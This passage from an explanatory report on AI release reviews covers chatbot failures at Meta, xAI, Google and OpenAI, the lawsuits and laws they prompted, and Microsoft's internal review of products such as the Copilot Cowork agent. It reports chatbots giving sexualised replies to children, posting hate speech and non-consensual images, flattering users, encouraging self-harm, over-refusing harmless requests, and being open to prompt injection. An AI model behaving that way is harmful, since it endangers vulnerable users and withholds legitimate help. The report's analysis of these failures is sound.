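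According to OpenAI's own figures in the same summary, about 99 per cent of its newer models' replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm followed its policies, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but if each reply independently had a 1 per cent chance of violating the policies, about 39 per cent of 50-reply conversations would still include a violation.

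### Meta's rules for conversations with children

Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried a Reuters report. One reply classed as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters obtained the document and published its findings in August 2025.

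The rules did prohibit a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another line that prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. But the first limit, as reported, would not have protected a fifteen-year-old, and neither limit prevented a chatbot from acting as a child's romantic partner.

Other sections were just as permissive. The document banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demeaned people because of characteristics such as race. One example of an acceptable response was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent. The document also allowed a chatbot to invent a story about a living person having a sexually transmitted infection, as long as the chatbot added that the story was untrue.

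According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved these rules. Some of the people who wrote them had clearly thought about difficult requests in detail. They suggested, for example, responding to a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

One possible explanation is that the document set a minimum standard. According to the document, the permitted outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Social media companies have long written such rules to decide which users' posts to remove, and they may leave up posts they would never write themselves. Meta's chatbots, however, produced troubling material. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing such material is different from allowing a user to post it.

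More testing against the same rules would not have found the problem. If a tester had posed as a child and the chatbot had flirted, a grader following the rules would have had to mark the reply as acceptable. A classifier trained on those graders' labels would also have accepted it.

Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to related plans before the chatbots' release in early 2024. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes internal messages that became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it was defensible to market romantic chatbot characters under 18 to adults. Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block them.

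The messages are mixed on Mark Zuckerberg's part in the decisions. In February 2024, one employee relayed that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

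Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents and said the documents showed Zuckerberg asking for limits. The attorney general did have a reason to choose the most damaging messages for the lawsuit, and Zuckerberg wrote none of those cited in the filing. The messages still show that people responsible for child safety raised concerns about romantic chatbots in writing, but they don't show whether Sinha or Davis saw or approved the later rules.

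Meta confirmed that the leaked document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages on romantic role-play with children, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left other passages that Reuters had asked about unchanged, and it declined to share the revised document.

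In a letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office argued that the timing showed Meta had no regard for child safety, since it had not changed the rules until journalists found them. Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023. In January 2026 Meta went further and removed teenagers' access to its AI companions altogether until it had built a new version. The company could have done this two years earlier, when its staff were asking for parents to be able to turn the chatbots off.

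### Grok's posts and pictures

People on Musk's social network X can get a reply from Grok, xAI's chatbot, by mentioning its name in a post. On 8 July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

xAI already knew that a few lines of instructions could have serious effects. In May 2025 Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process, and promised stricter checks. In early July it added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

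xAI removed that instruction once the antisemitic posts appeared, but in its apology on 12 July it attributed the posts instead to an update that had activated outdated code for 16 hours. The code included instructions to be unafraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. A bot with those instructions could respond to an antisemitic post in the same spirit. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not the cause.

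Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. As with Tay nine years earlier, some users had provoked it, but they did so with ordinary public posts, which Grok was designed to read and answer. xAI could have tried the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts before using them on X, but it didn't mention any such test in its apology. The company removed the outdated code and reorganised the system to prevent a repeat.

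In the second Grok episode, which began in late December 2025, many people asked Grok to alter photographs of women on X to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the woman's own picture. Some of the images showed children.

In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. The same month, The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised pictures of women. Both organisations used AI models to classify the images.

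Sampling error has little effect on the larger estimate, because a random sample of 20,000 measures a share of about 65 per cent to within one percentage point. The figure for children is less precise because it corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's definition of a sexualised image matters more. It included people in swimwear and underwear as well as those in sexual poses, and the Center didn't check whether the person in each picture had consented. Some users may have asked for bikini pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist, so the 3 million is an estimate of sexualised images, not victims. Even if only one in ten showed a real person without consent, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

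xAI had chosen to allow more sexual content than its competitors. In August 2025 it had launched a "spicy" setting for its video generator, and a journalist soon obtained topless footage of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The company therefore had a public warning, months before the wave of altered photographs, that its tools could sexualise real people. Staff at xAI and X had also repeatedly warned management about the sexual and otherwise inappropriate images that Grok could produce, according to reports in early 2026 by CNN and The Washington Post, which cited people with inside knowledge.

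X first responded by warning users that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said that Grok refused illegal requests, and that if hostile prompts produced something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately. He was describing a jailbreak, but many of the requests simply asked for a bikini. In Google DeepMind's terms, these users engaged in malicious use but didn't need malicious abuse, because Grok did what they asked.

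On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make sexualised images of real people there, but subscribers could still use it to harass women. About a week later, X announced that it had blocked all users from using Grok on X to put real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters still obtained some sexualised images from Grok after telling it that the people shown did not consent.

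### Gemini's historical pictures

Unlike in the other cases, a safeguard caused the harm in Google's Gemini. Google added image generation to the chatbot in early February 2024. Within weeks, people who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers or medieval popes produced similarly inaccurate results, and Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people.

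Google knew before the launch about the opposite problem, that image generators tend to repeat stereotypes. Microsoft's testers found this when they asked for pictures of a secretary and a boss. A product for customers all over the world should not show only white people when somebody asks for a footballer, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people.

Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at the company, explained the fault in a blog post. He wrote that the tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

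Google has not published its pre-launch tests, so outsiders don't know whether anyone tried historical prompts. A test that measured only the variety of people in the pictures would have given the product a high score. To find the fault, testers also needed to include requests with a known correct answer, just as a test for harmful replies needs some harmless questions to reveal over-refusal. If the homework bot could draw, a history teacher testing it would probably have asked for pictures of the Second World War early on.

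Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results unacceptable and promised better launch procedures and more red teaming. About six months later, Google brought back pictures of people with a newer image model, at first only for paying customers. It still prohibited realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children.

### Comparing the causes

A better benchmark would have helped in only some of these cases. The measures in the table's last column are guesses made with hindsight, and each company would also have had to act on what it found.

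| Release | Main cause | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No sycophancy test, and managers overruled testers | A test for flattery, or a delay to investigate the testers' doubts |
| Meta's chatbots | An approved rule that allowed the harm | Child safety specialists with the power to reject the rule |
| Grok's posts | Instructions to match users' tone | Trying the instructions on hostile posts |
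| Grok's images | A design that allowed edits of real people | A decision not to offer such edits |
| Gemini's images | A measure against bias that applied too widely | Historical prompts alongside modern ones |

A test for flattery could have given OpenAI's managers a measurement to weigh against the A/B results. Meta's reviewers first needed a different standard for what was acceptable. A tester could have shown within minutes that Grok would create a picture that put a stranger in a bikini, but someone with authority would still have had to decide that it shouldn't.

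People with relevant knowledge had raised doubts at OpenAI and Meta, and about Grok's images at xAI, so these companies had at least some of the information they needed. Google may not have had such information if nobody there tried historical prompts before the launch.

Famous failures are also a poor guide to how often reviews work. Suppose one company's reviewers catch 18 of 20 dangerous updates before release, while another company has only two dangerous updates and its reviewers miss both. Newspapers would report two scandals at each company, although the first company's reviewers caught 90 per cent of the dangerous updates and the second's caught none.

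Outsiders rarely hear about the 18, for the same reason they rarely hear about red-team tests of cancelled products. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public partly because OpenAI's head of safety systems agreed to discuss it. To estimate how often reviews succeed, researchers would need each company's records of every release it considered, including those it delayed, changed or abandoned.

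## Lawsuits and laws on what a model says

A court can order a company to produce its release records, which researchers can only request. By October 2026, nine US states and dozens of private plaintiffs were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the private suits apply traditional product liability to a new technology. The states rely more on consumer protection law. A plaintiff can win under either kind of law without showing that anyone attacked the product.

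### What a plaintiff must prove

A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when built exactly as planned. In California, a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design helped cause an injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Liability is strict, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the hungry girl's parents sued the homework company, they could point to the system prompt's instruction never to end a chat without an answer.

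The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, are suing OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to come off her seizure medication in about 25 days, without a doctor's approval. She died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build the stricter safeguard and chose not to use it for medical advice.

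The comparison shows that a firm limit is technically possible, but not that it would suit medicine. A bot that refused every question about medication would also refuse a patient who asked what to do about a missed dose.

The family must also prove causation. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that neither this finding nor the low level of medication in her body establishes OpenAI's legal responsibility. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT should not replace professional care. It added that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

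Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made this argument in October against three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A 1991 federal appeals court decision gives the argument some support. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two readers who fell seriously ill after relying on it. But the same court accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, since pilots use them much like a compass. A chatbot that writes one person a dosing schedule is arguably more like the chart.

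Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, took a middle position in the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction would be hard to apply to the compliment on the girl's willpower, which is both an opinion and a result of how the company built the bot.

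To win a claim for failure to warn, the plaintiff must prove that the maker knew or should have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, that it gave no adequate warning, and that this failure helped cause the injury. Causation may be hard to prove with chatbots, because OpenAI could argue that a warning would not have helped, citing Cheng and colleagues' finding that labelling advice as AI-written made no significant difference. A specific warning to parents about long, late conversations might have had more effect.

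Negligence concerns the company's conduct. A plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused an injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula, under which a company should take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose a week of testing with a counsellor would cost the homework company $50,000 and cut the yearly chance of a serious injury to a pupil from 3 to 1 per cent. If such an injury caused a $5 million loss, the tests would prevent an average loss of $100,000 a year, so skipping them would look negligent.

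The company must also have been able to foresee the harm. In one of the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument would be weaker if staff had already noticed the user. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged gunman in the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not told the police.

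To prove deception, a state needs to show much less about the injury. Under the test in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a statement, omission or practice must be "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Florida doesn't have to show why a particular person died. If the homework company advertised its bot as safe for teenagers after testing it only for prompt injection, the advertisement could be deceptive even if no attack ever succeeded.

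A company can owe up to $10,000 for each wilful violation in Florida, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $1 billion. A company can't necessarily avoid liability by saying nothing about safety, because omissions count and the same law prohibits unfair practices. Florida argues that OpenAI's practices were unfair because users suffered substantial injuries that they could not reasonably have avoided and that were not outweighed by any benefit. OpenAI can reply that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes.

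A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as public health. If a state proves that a company created one, it can ask the court to make the company stop or repair the damage, without tracing each victim's injury. Florida alleges that the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT are a public nuisance, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains. States have used the theory against opioid makers with mixed results. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law covered the sale of a lawful product.

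### The families' suits

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known private case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Like the Wans, they point out that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material more firmly than conversations about self-harm.

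In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and it blamed his misuse of the product. The referrals are relevant, but they don't establish whether other replies in the same conversations made things worse. "Misuse" also means something different here than in security, since breaking the terms of service is not an attack. Under product law, makers are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee.

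Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with about a dozen others in a single proceeding. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The judge appointed a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, and the litigation could last for years.

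One family's case can also raise a separate question of causation for each death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state suit concerns whether the chatbot contributed to her death, while his estate's federal suit concerns his own. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve it.

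The newer suits include one by the parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026 at 15. He had used ChatGPT for nearly three years, mostly for homework and hobbies, before he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that the chatbot gradually moved on to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and OpenAI alerted nobody. If the account is accurate, a filter that flagged only heavy use would not have flagged him.

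Character.AI and Google, which had hired the app's founders and licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and those of families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the app had contributed to the deaths, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

### The states' suits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. The attorney general alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to families as safe while rushing its safety tests. He quotes Altman's April 2025 remark that developers learn to make systems safe by releasing them while the stakes are relatively low, and replies that the stakes were not low for the people who were harmed.

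A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT, end features that prolong conversations, and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models. In late October the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction as a request.

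Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each state filed in its own courts, but they share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and used flattery to build dependence. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, so these consumer suits cover security as well as harmful replies.

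The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge could find the advertising misleading without granting that restriction, which goes far beyond correcting an advertisement.

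In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It said it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry. The point about imperfection is a reasonable reply to the charge that ChatGPT sometimes fails, but is less convincing as a reply to the charge that OpenAI concealed how often. Many of the incidents may predate the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, but the states reply that new safeguards don't prove the product is now safe enough.

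*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) discussed the eight suits on 4 December, seven weeks after the filing, when the states' claims were still allegations.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for material that other people provide. The most relevant rulings concern social media. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again rejected a Section 230 defence and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial. In February 2026 another California judge tentatively refused to apply the law to the state's claim that TikTok's design is addictive. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable.

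These plaintiffs succeeded by blaming the platforms' design rather than other users' posts. A chatbot company has an even weaker claim to the Section 230 defence because its own model writes the replies. It could still argue that the model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's request. Conway did not decide this point because Character.AI had not relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit.

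Character.AI relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech. The company could still raise the argument again with more evidence, so the ruling doesn't establish that chatbots have no protection. She also accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

The same dispute has arisen over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, much as a library is not liable for what a reader does with a chemistry book. A victim's widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, Mathur-Ashton (2026)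 reported on 25 November in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. OpenAI's argument fits a request for facts about a gun better than it fits the girl's conversation, because a compliment on her willpower is not factual information.

### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate imagery and child abuse material. The ban followed the wave of sexualised pictures that Grok posted on X. It covers the systems as well as the pictures, so regulators can act against an app that undresses people in photographs before there is a victim. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or, for a large company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

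A general image generator is a harder case, because its developer may not want such pictures but may have done too little to prevent them. The main question is then how good its safeguards are. A developer that had never tested whether its product could be used to digitally undress a stranger would struggle to show that its safeguards worked, so the ban gives companies a strong reason to test before release.

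California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. To offer one, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

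If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law requires a protocol but no test to show that it works. A company could comply with a filter that recognises only the word "suicide", which would miss the girl. The homework bot might not count as a companion. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the chatbot failed to detect them.

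New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025. Its attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so the state can act before a user comes to harm.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A developer could obey it without ever testing an image generator, and the woman in the picture would already have been harmed by the time a platform removed it. None of these three American laws requires a company to hold a release review, which is still mostly left to voluntary standards.

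### What court papers add to the evidence

Lawsuits can reveal conversations that researchers would otherwise never see. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of her former partner, whom she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A complete log can show how a chatbot's replies changed over weeks and whether it repeated a mistake after the user mentioned being in danger. Internal messages can show who knew about a fault and when, as they did for Meta's child safety staff in New Mexico's suit.

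Sworn testimony carries more weight than a press statement because witnesses can be cross-examined and punished for lying. In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read parts of his diary to a jury in Elon Musk's suit against the company. Florida now quotes his diary entries about making money. The entries are evidence of a motive to hurry, but they don't show that OpenAI skipped a particular test.

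A complaint is much weaker evidence than a log or testimony because one side writes it to win the case. Florida's attorney general claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief". Much of what he alleges about rushed safety tests comes from news stories and former employees. These sources may be right, but repeating their claims in a complaint doesn't independently confirm them.

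Complaints also focus on the worst replies. Florida's complaint quotes several bizarre conspiracy claims from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Even a dozen such conversations would be only about one in 4,000 of those reviewed. The complaint also gives an error rate of around 45 per cent for questions about world events, but that figure covers several companies' chatbots, so it can't be used as ChatGPT's rate.

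The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of risk. Lawyers tend to take cases with severe injuries and a surviving chat log, and a person whom ChatGPT talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. Fifty suits against a product with a billion weekly users could therefore greatly overstate how often an ordinary conversation ends badly. The count also leaves out milder harms, such as a pupil who slowly stops calling his friends, because few people would sue over them.

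Court cases are slow too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after Bowen Wan's estimated death, so a verdict in her parents' case will concern a model the public can no longer use in ChatGPT. Settlements may also end a case before the most useful records become public. Garcia's suit led to a ruling on whether an app can be a product, but not to a trial where Character.AI's staff had to explain what they had tested before letting teenagers use the app.

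## How ethical review and security testing meet before release

Companies that review their AI products before release mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. Microsoft publishes a yearly account of its rules that describes the procedure in some detail but contains much less information about the results.

### Two sets of rules at Microsoft

An AI product at Microsoft has to satisfy two sets of internal rules. The Security Development Lifecycle, which is about twenty years old, covers how to build software that withstands attackers. The Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019, addresses the harm an AI product may do to people. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), security reviews usually take place during initial design, before each release phase or major update, and at least once a year.

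Microsoft recently rewrote the Standard to reflect its different roles in developing and deploying AI, Mitchell (2026) reported in September in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed, including security staff. Some requirements now apply to every product of a given type, and others only in particular situations. For example, if a chatbot holds open-ended conversations, remembers its users and adapts to them, its makers must take steps to stop it from behaving like a person and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people must get stronger protection.

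The homework bot remembers recent chats and encourages its users, so these rules would probably apply to it. A reviewer would then have reason to check how it talks to a lonely pupil late at night, even if none of its replies contained forbidden content.

A Microsoft team first answers a few factual questions about its product, and software then assigns the requirements that fit. This saves experts' time, but a wrong answer can leave a product with the wrong requirements. If the homework company described its bot only as a tool for explaining school subjects, it might never receive the rules on emotional conversations. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

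From July 2025 to June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review, or about ten every working day. Microsoft reported just over 1,300 for 2024.

A product also needs a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft held more than 450 of these reviews in the same twelve months, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 held since 2019. More than 30 per cent concerned agents or similar autonomous features.

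This screening is older than the new Standard. Microsoft (2022) had teams check, as part of the impact assessment, whether their system qualified as a sensitive use or as a restricted use, which carries specific limits. Teams had to repeat the check at least once a year. Repeating it matters for a product like the homework bot because students can start confiding in a tool meant for algebra, even if no one planned for that use.

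### Who decides, and what changes

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page that probably describes an older structure, describes how the company escalates difficult cases. An employee reports the case, and a local "Responsible AI Champ" gathers the facts with the central Office of Responsible AI. Harder cases go to a working group of experts and, if necessary, to a committee that advises the company's senior leaders. Those leaders decide novel, high-impact cases. The page counts almost any scenario involving children as a possible risk of harm, so the homework bot would need a review.

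The page also describes a law enforcement agency's request for facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group refused to support its use at traffic stops because the technology wasn't mature enough to prevent serious harm when it made a mistake. The group allowed a trial version for the prisons, on condition that people kept control of the system and the agency trained its staff.

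Today a Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, oversees the programme in quarterly meetings. It meets too rarely to decide on ten releases a day, so other people must make nearly all the decisions. In its account of release reviews, Microsoft describes who advises the product teams but not who makes the final decision when a reviewer and a product team disagree.

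Reviewers can impose conditions on a product, as Microsoft's did with Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. Microsoft identified a risk that the draft would not match the radiologist's findings, and the reviewers issued requirements that shaped the product. The feature is off by default, and a draft can't enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and approved it. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports before a wider release. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Those figures suggest that the drafts were useful, but they don't measure accuracy, because a tired radiologist can accept a wrong draft.

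Copilot Cowork went through both kinds of review. It is an agent that can send emails, arrange meetings and carry out other tasks in a user's work account. Because it acts for people, it needed a Sensitive Uses review, and the reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team to identify its main risks. These included prompt injection and jailbreaks as well as harmful content and inaccurate answers.

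Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instruction. This approval step can keep Cowork from emailing a confidential file because of a hidden instruction, or from letting its own mistake reach a customer. The exception might weaken this safeguard, since someone who tells an agent to answer all their emails may have approved more than they realise. Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, which protects them from an ordinary manager rather than from an attacker.

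Microsoft says its tests found that Cowork was more resistant to these risks, but gives no failure rates. It released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

Microsoft has also built a shared method of threat modelling for agents into both the Security Development Lifecycle and the Responsible AI Standard. Teams look for ways an agent could misuse a tool, gain permissions it shouldn't have, interfere with other agents, or act on false information planted in its memory. More than 3,000 engineers have attended workshops on the method. It suits products whose actions can do damage. The homework company could use it to examine the bot's web browsing, though like other threat modelling, it would probably miss the girl's case.

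### What the number of reviews doesn't show

Microsoft's totals show how many products reached its reviewers, not how many the reviewers changed or stopped. A company that approved 445 of 450 products unchanged and asked for small changes to five would report the same annual total as one that ordered major changes to 200 of its 450, delayed 40 and rejected ten.

The number of rejections would help outsiders judge an ethical review process, but it could also mislead them. If teams know that reviewers will reject a romantic chatbot for children, they may never propose one, so a strict process could record few rejections. Outsiders would learn more from the reasons for each decision. Microsoft's case studies show that its reviews sometimes change a product, but the company chose which cases to describe.

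The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under it, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework doesn't cover chatbots that flatter people, and for GPT-4o, OpenAI's managers trusted user ratings over their testers' doubts. OpenAI is publicly known to have cancelled a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, while Microsoft's totals don't show whether it has done the same.

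Microsoft has a comparable framework for its most capable models, in which it promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Like OpenAI's, this commitment concerns dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so it would be little help to the girl.

A company that rents a model can't rely on its maker's review alone. Before Microsoft added speech to Copilot in 2024, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o again. Internal and external red teams examined the model alone and the finished application, with and without safeguards. The product team then added a mechanism to block speech that differed too much from the available voices, so that Copilot would not imitate a real person. The homework company also needs its own tests, because the model's developer hasn't tested the model with the company's system prompt, tools and pupils.

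### What the published standards ask for

A small company can use an existing procedure, the *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. It applies NIST's general framework for AI risk to generative models. It lists 12 risks and suggests actions under four headings, which are govern (setting rules and responsibilities), map (finding risks), measure (testing for them) and manage (reducing them). Microsoft organises its own programme under the same headings.

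Both of the homework company's problems are on NIST's list. The information security category covers the hidden instruction in the worksheet. The dangerous content category includes recommendations to self-harm, and another category covers over-reliance on AI and emotional entanglement with it. A company that followed the profile would test for all of these before release and plan how to report incidents.

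The profile is voluntary. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the underlying framework. That instruction doesn't concern self-harm or security, so the profile's parts on those topics are still a sensible checklist for the homework company.

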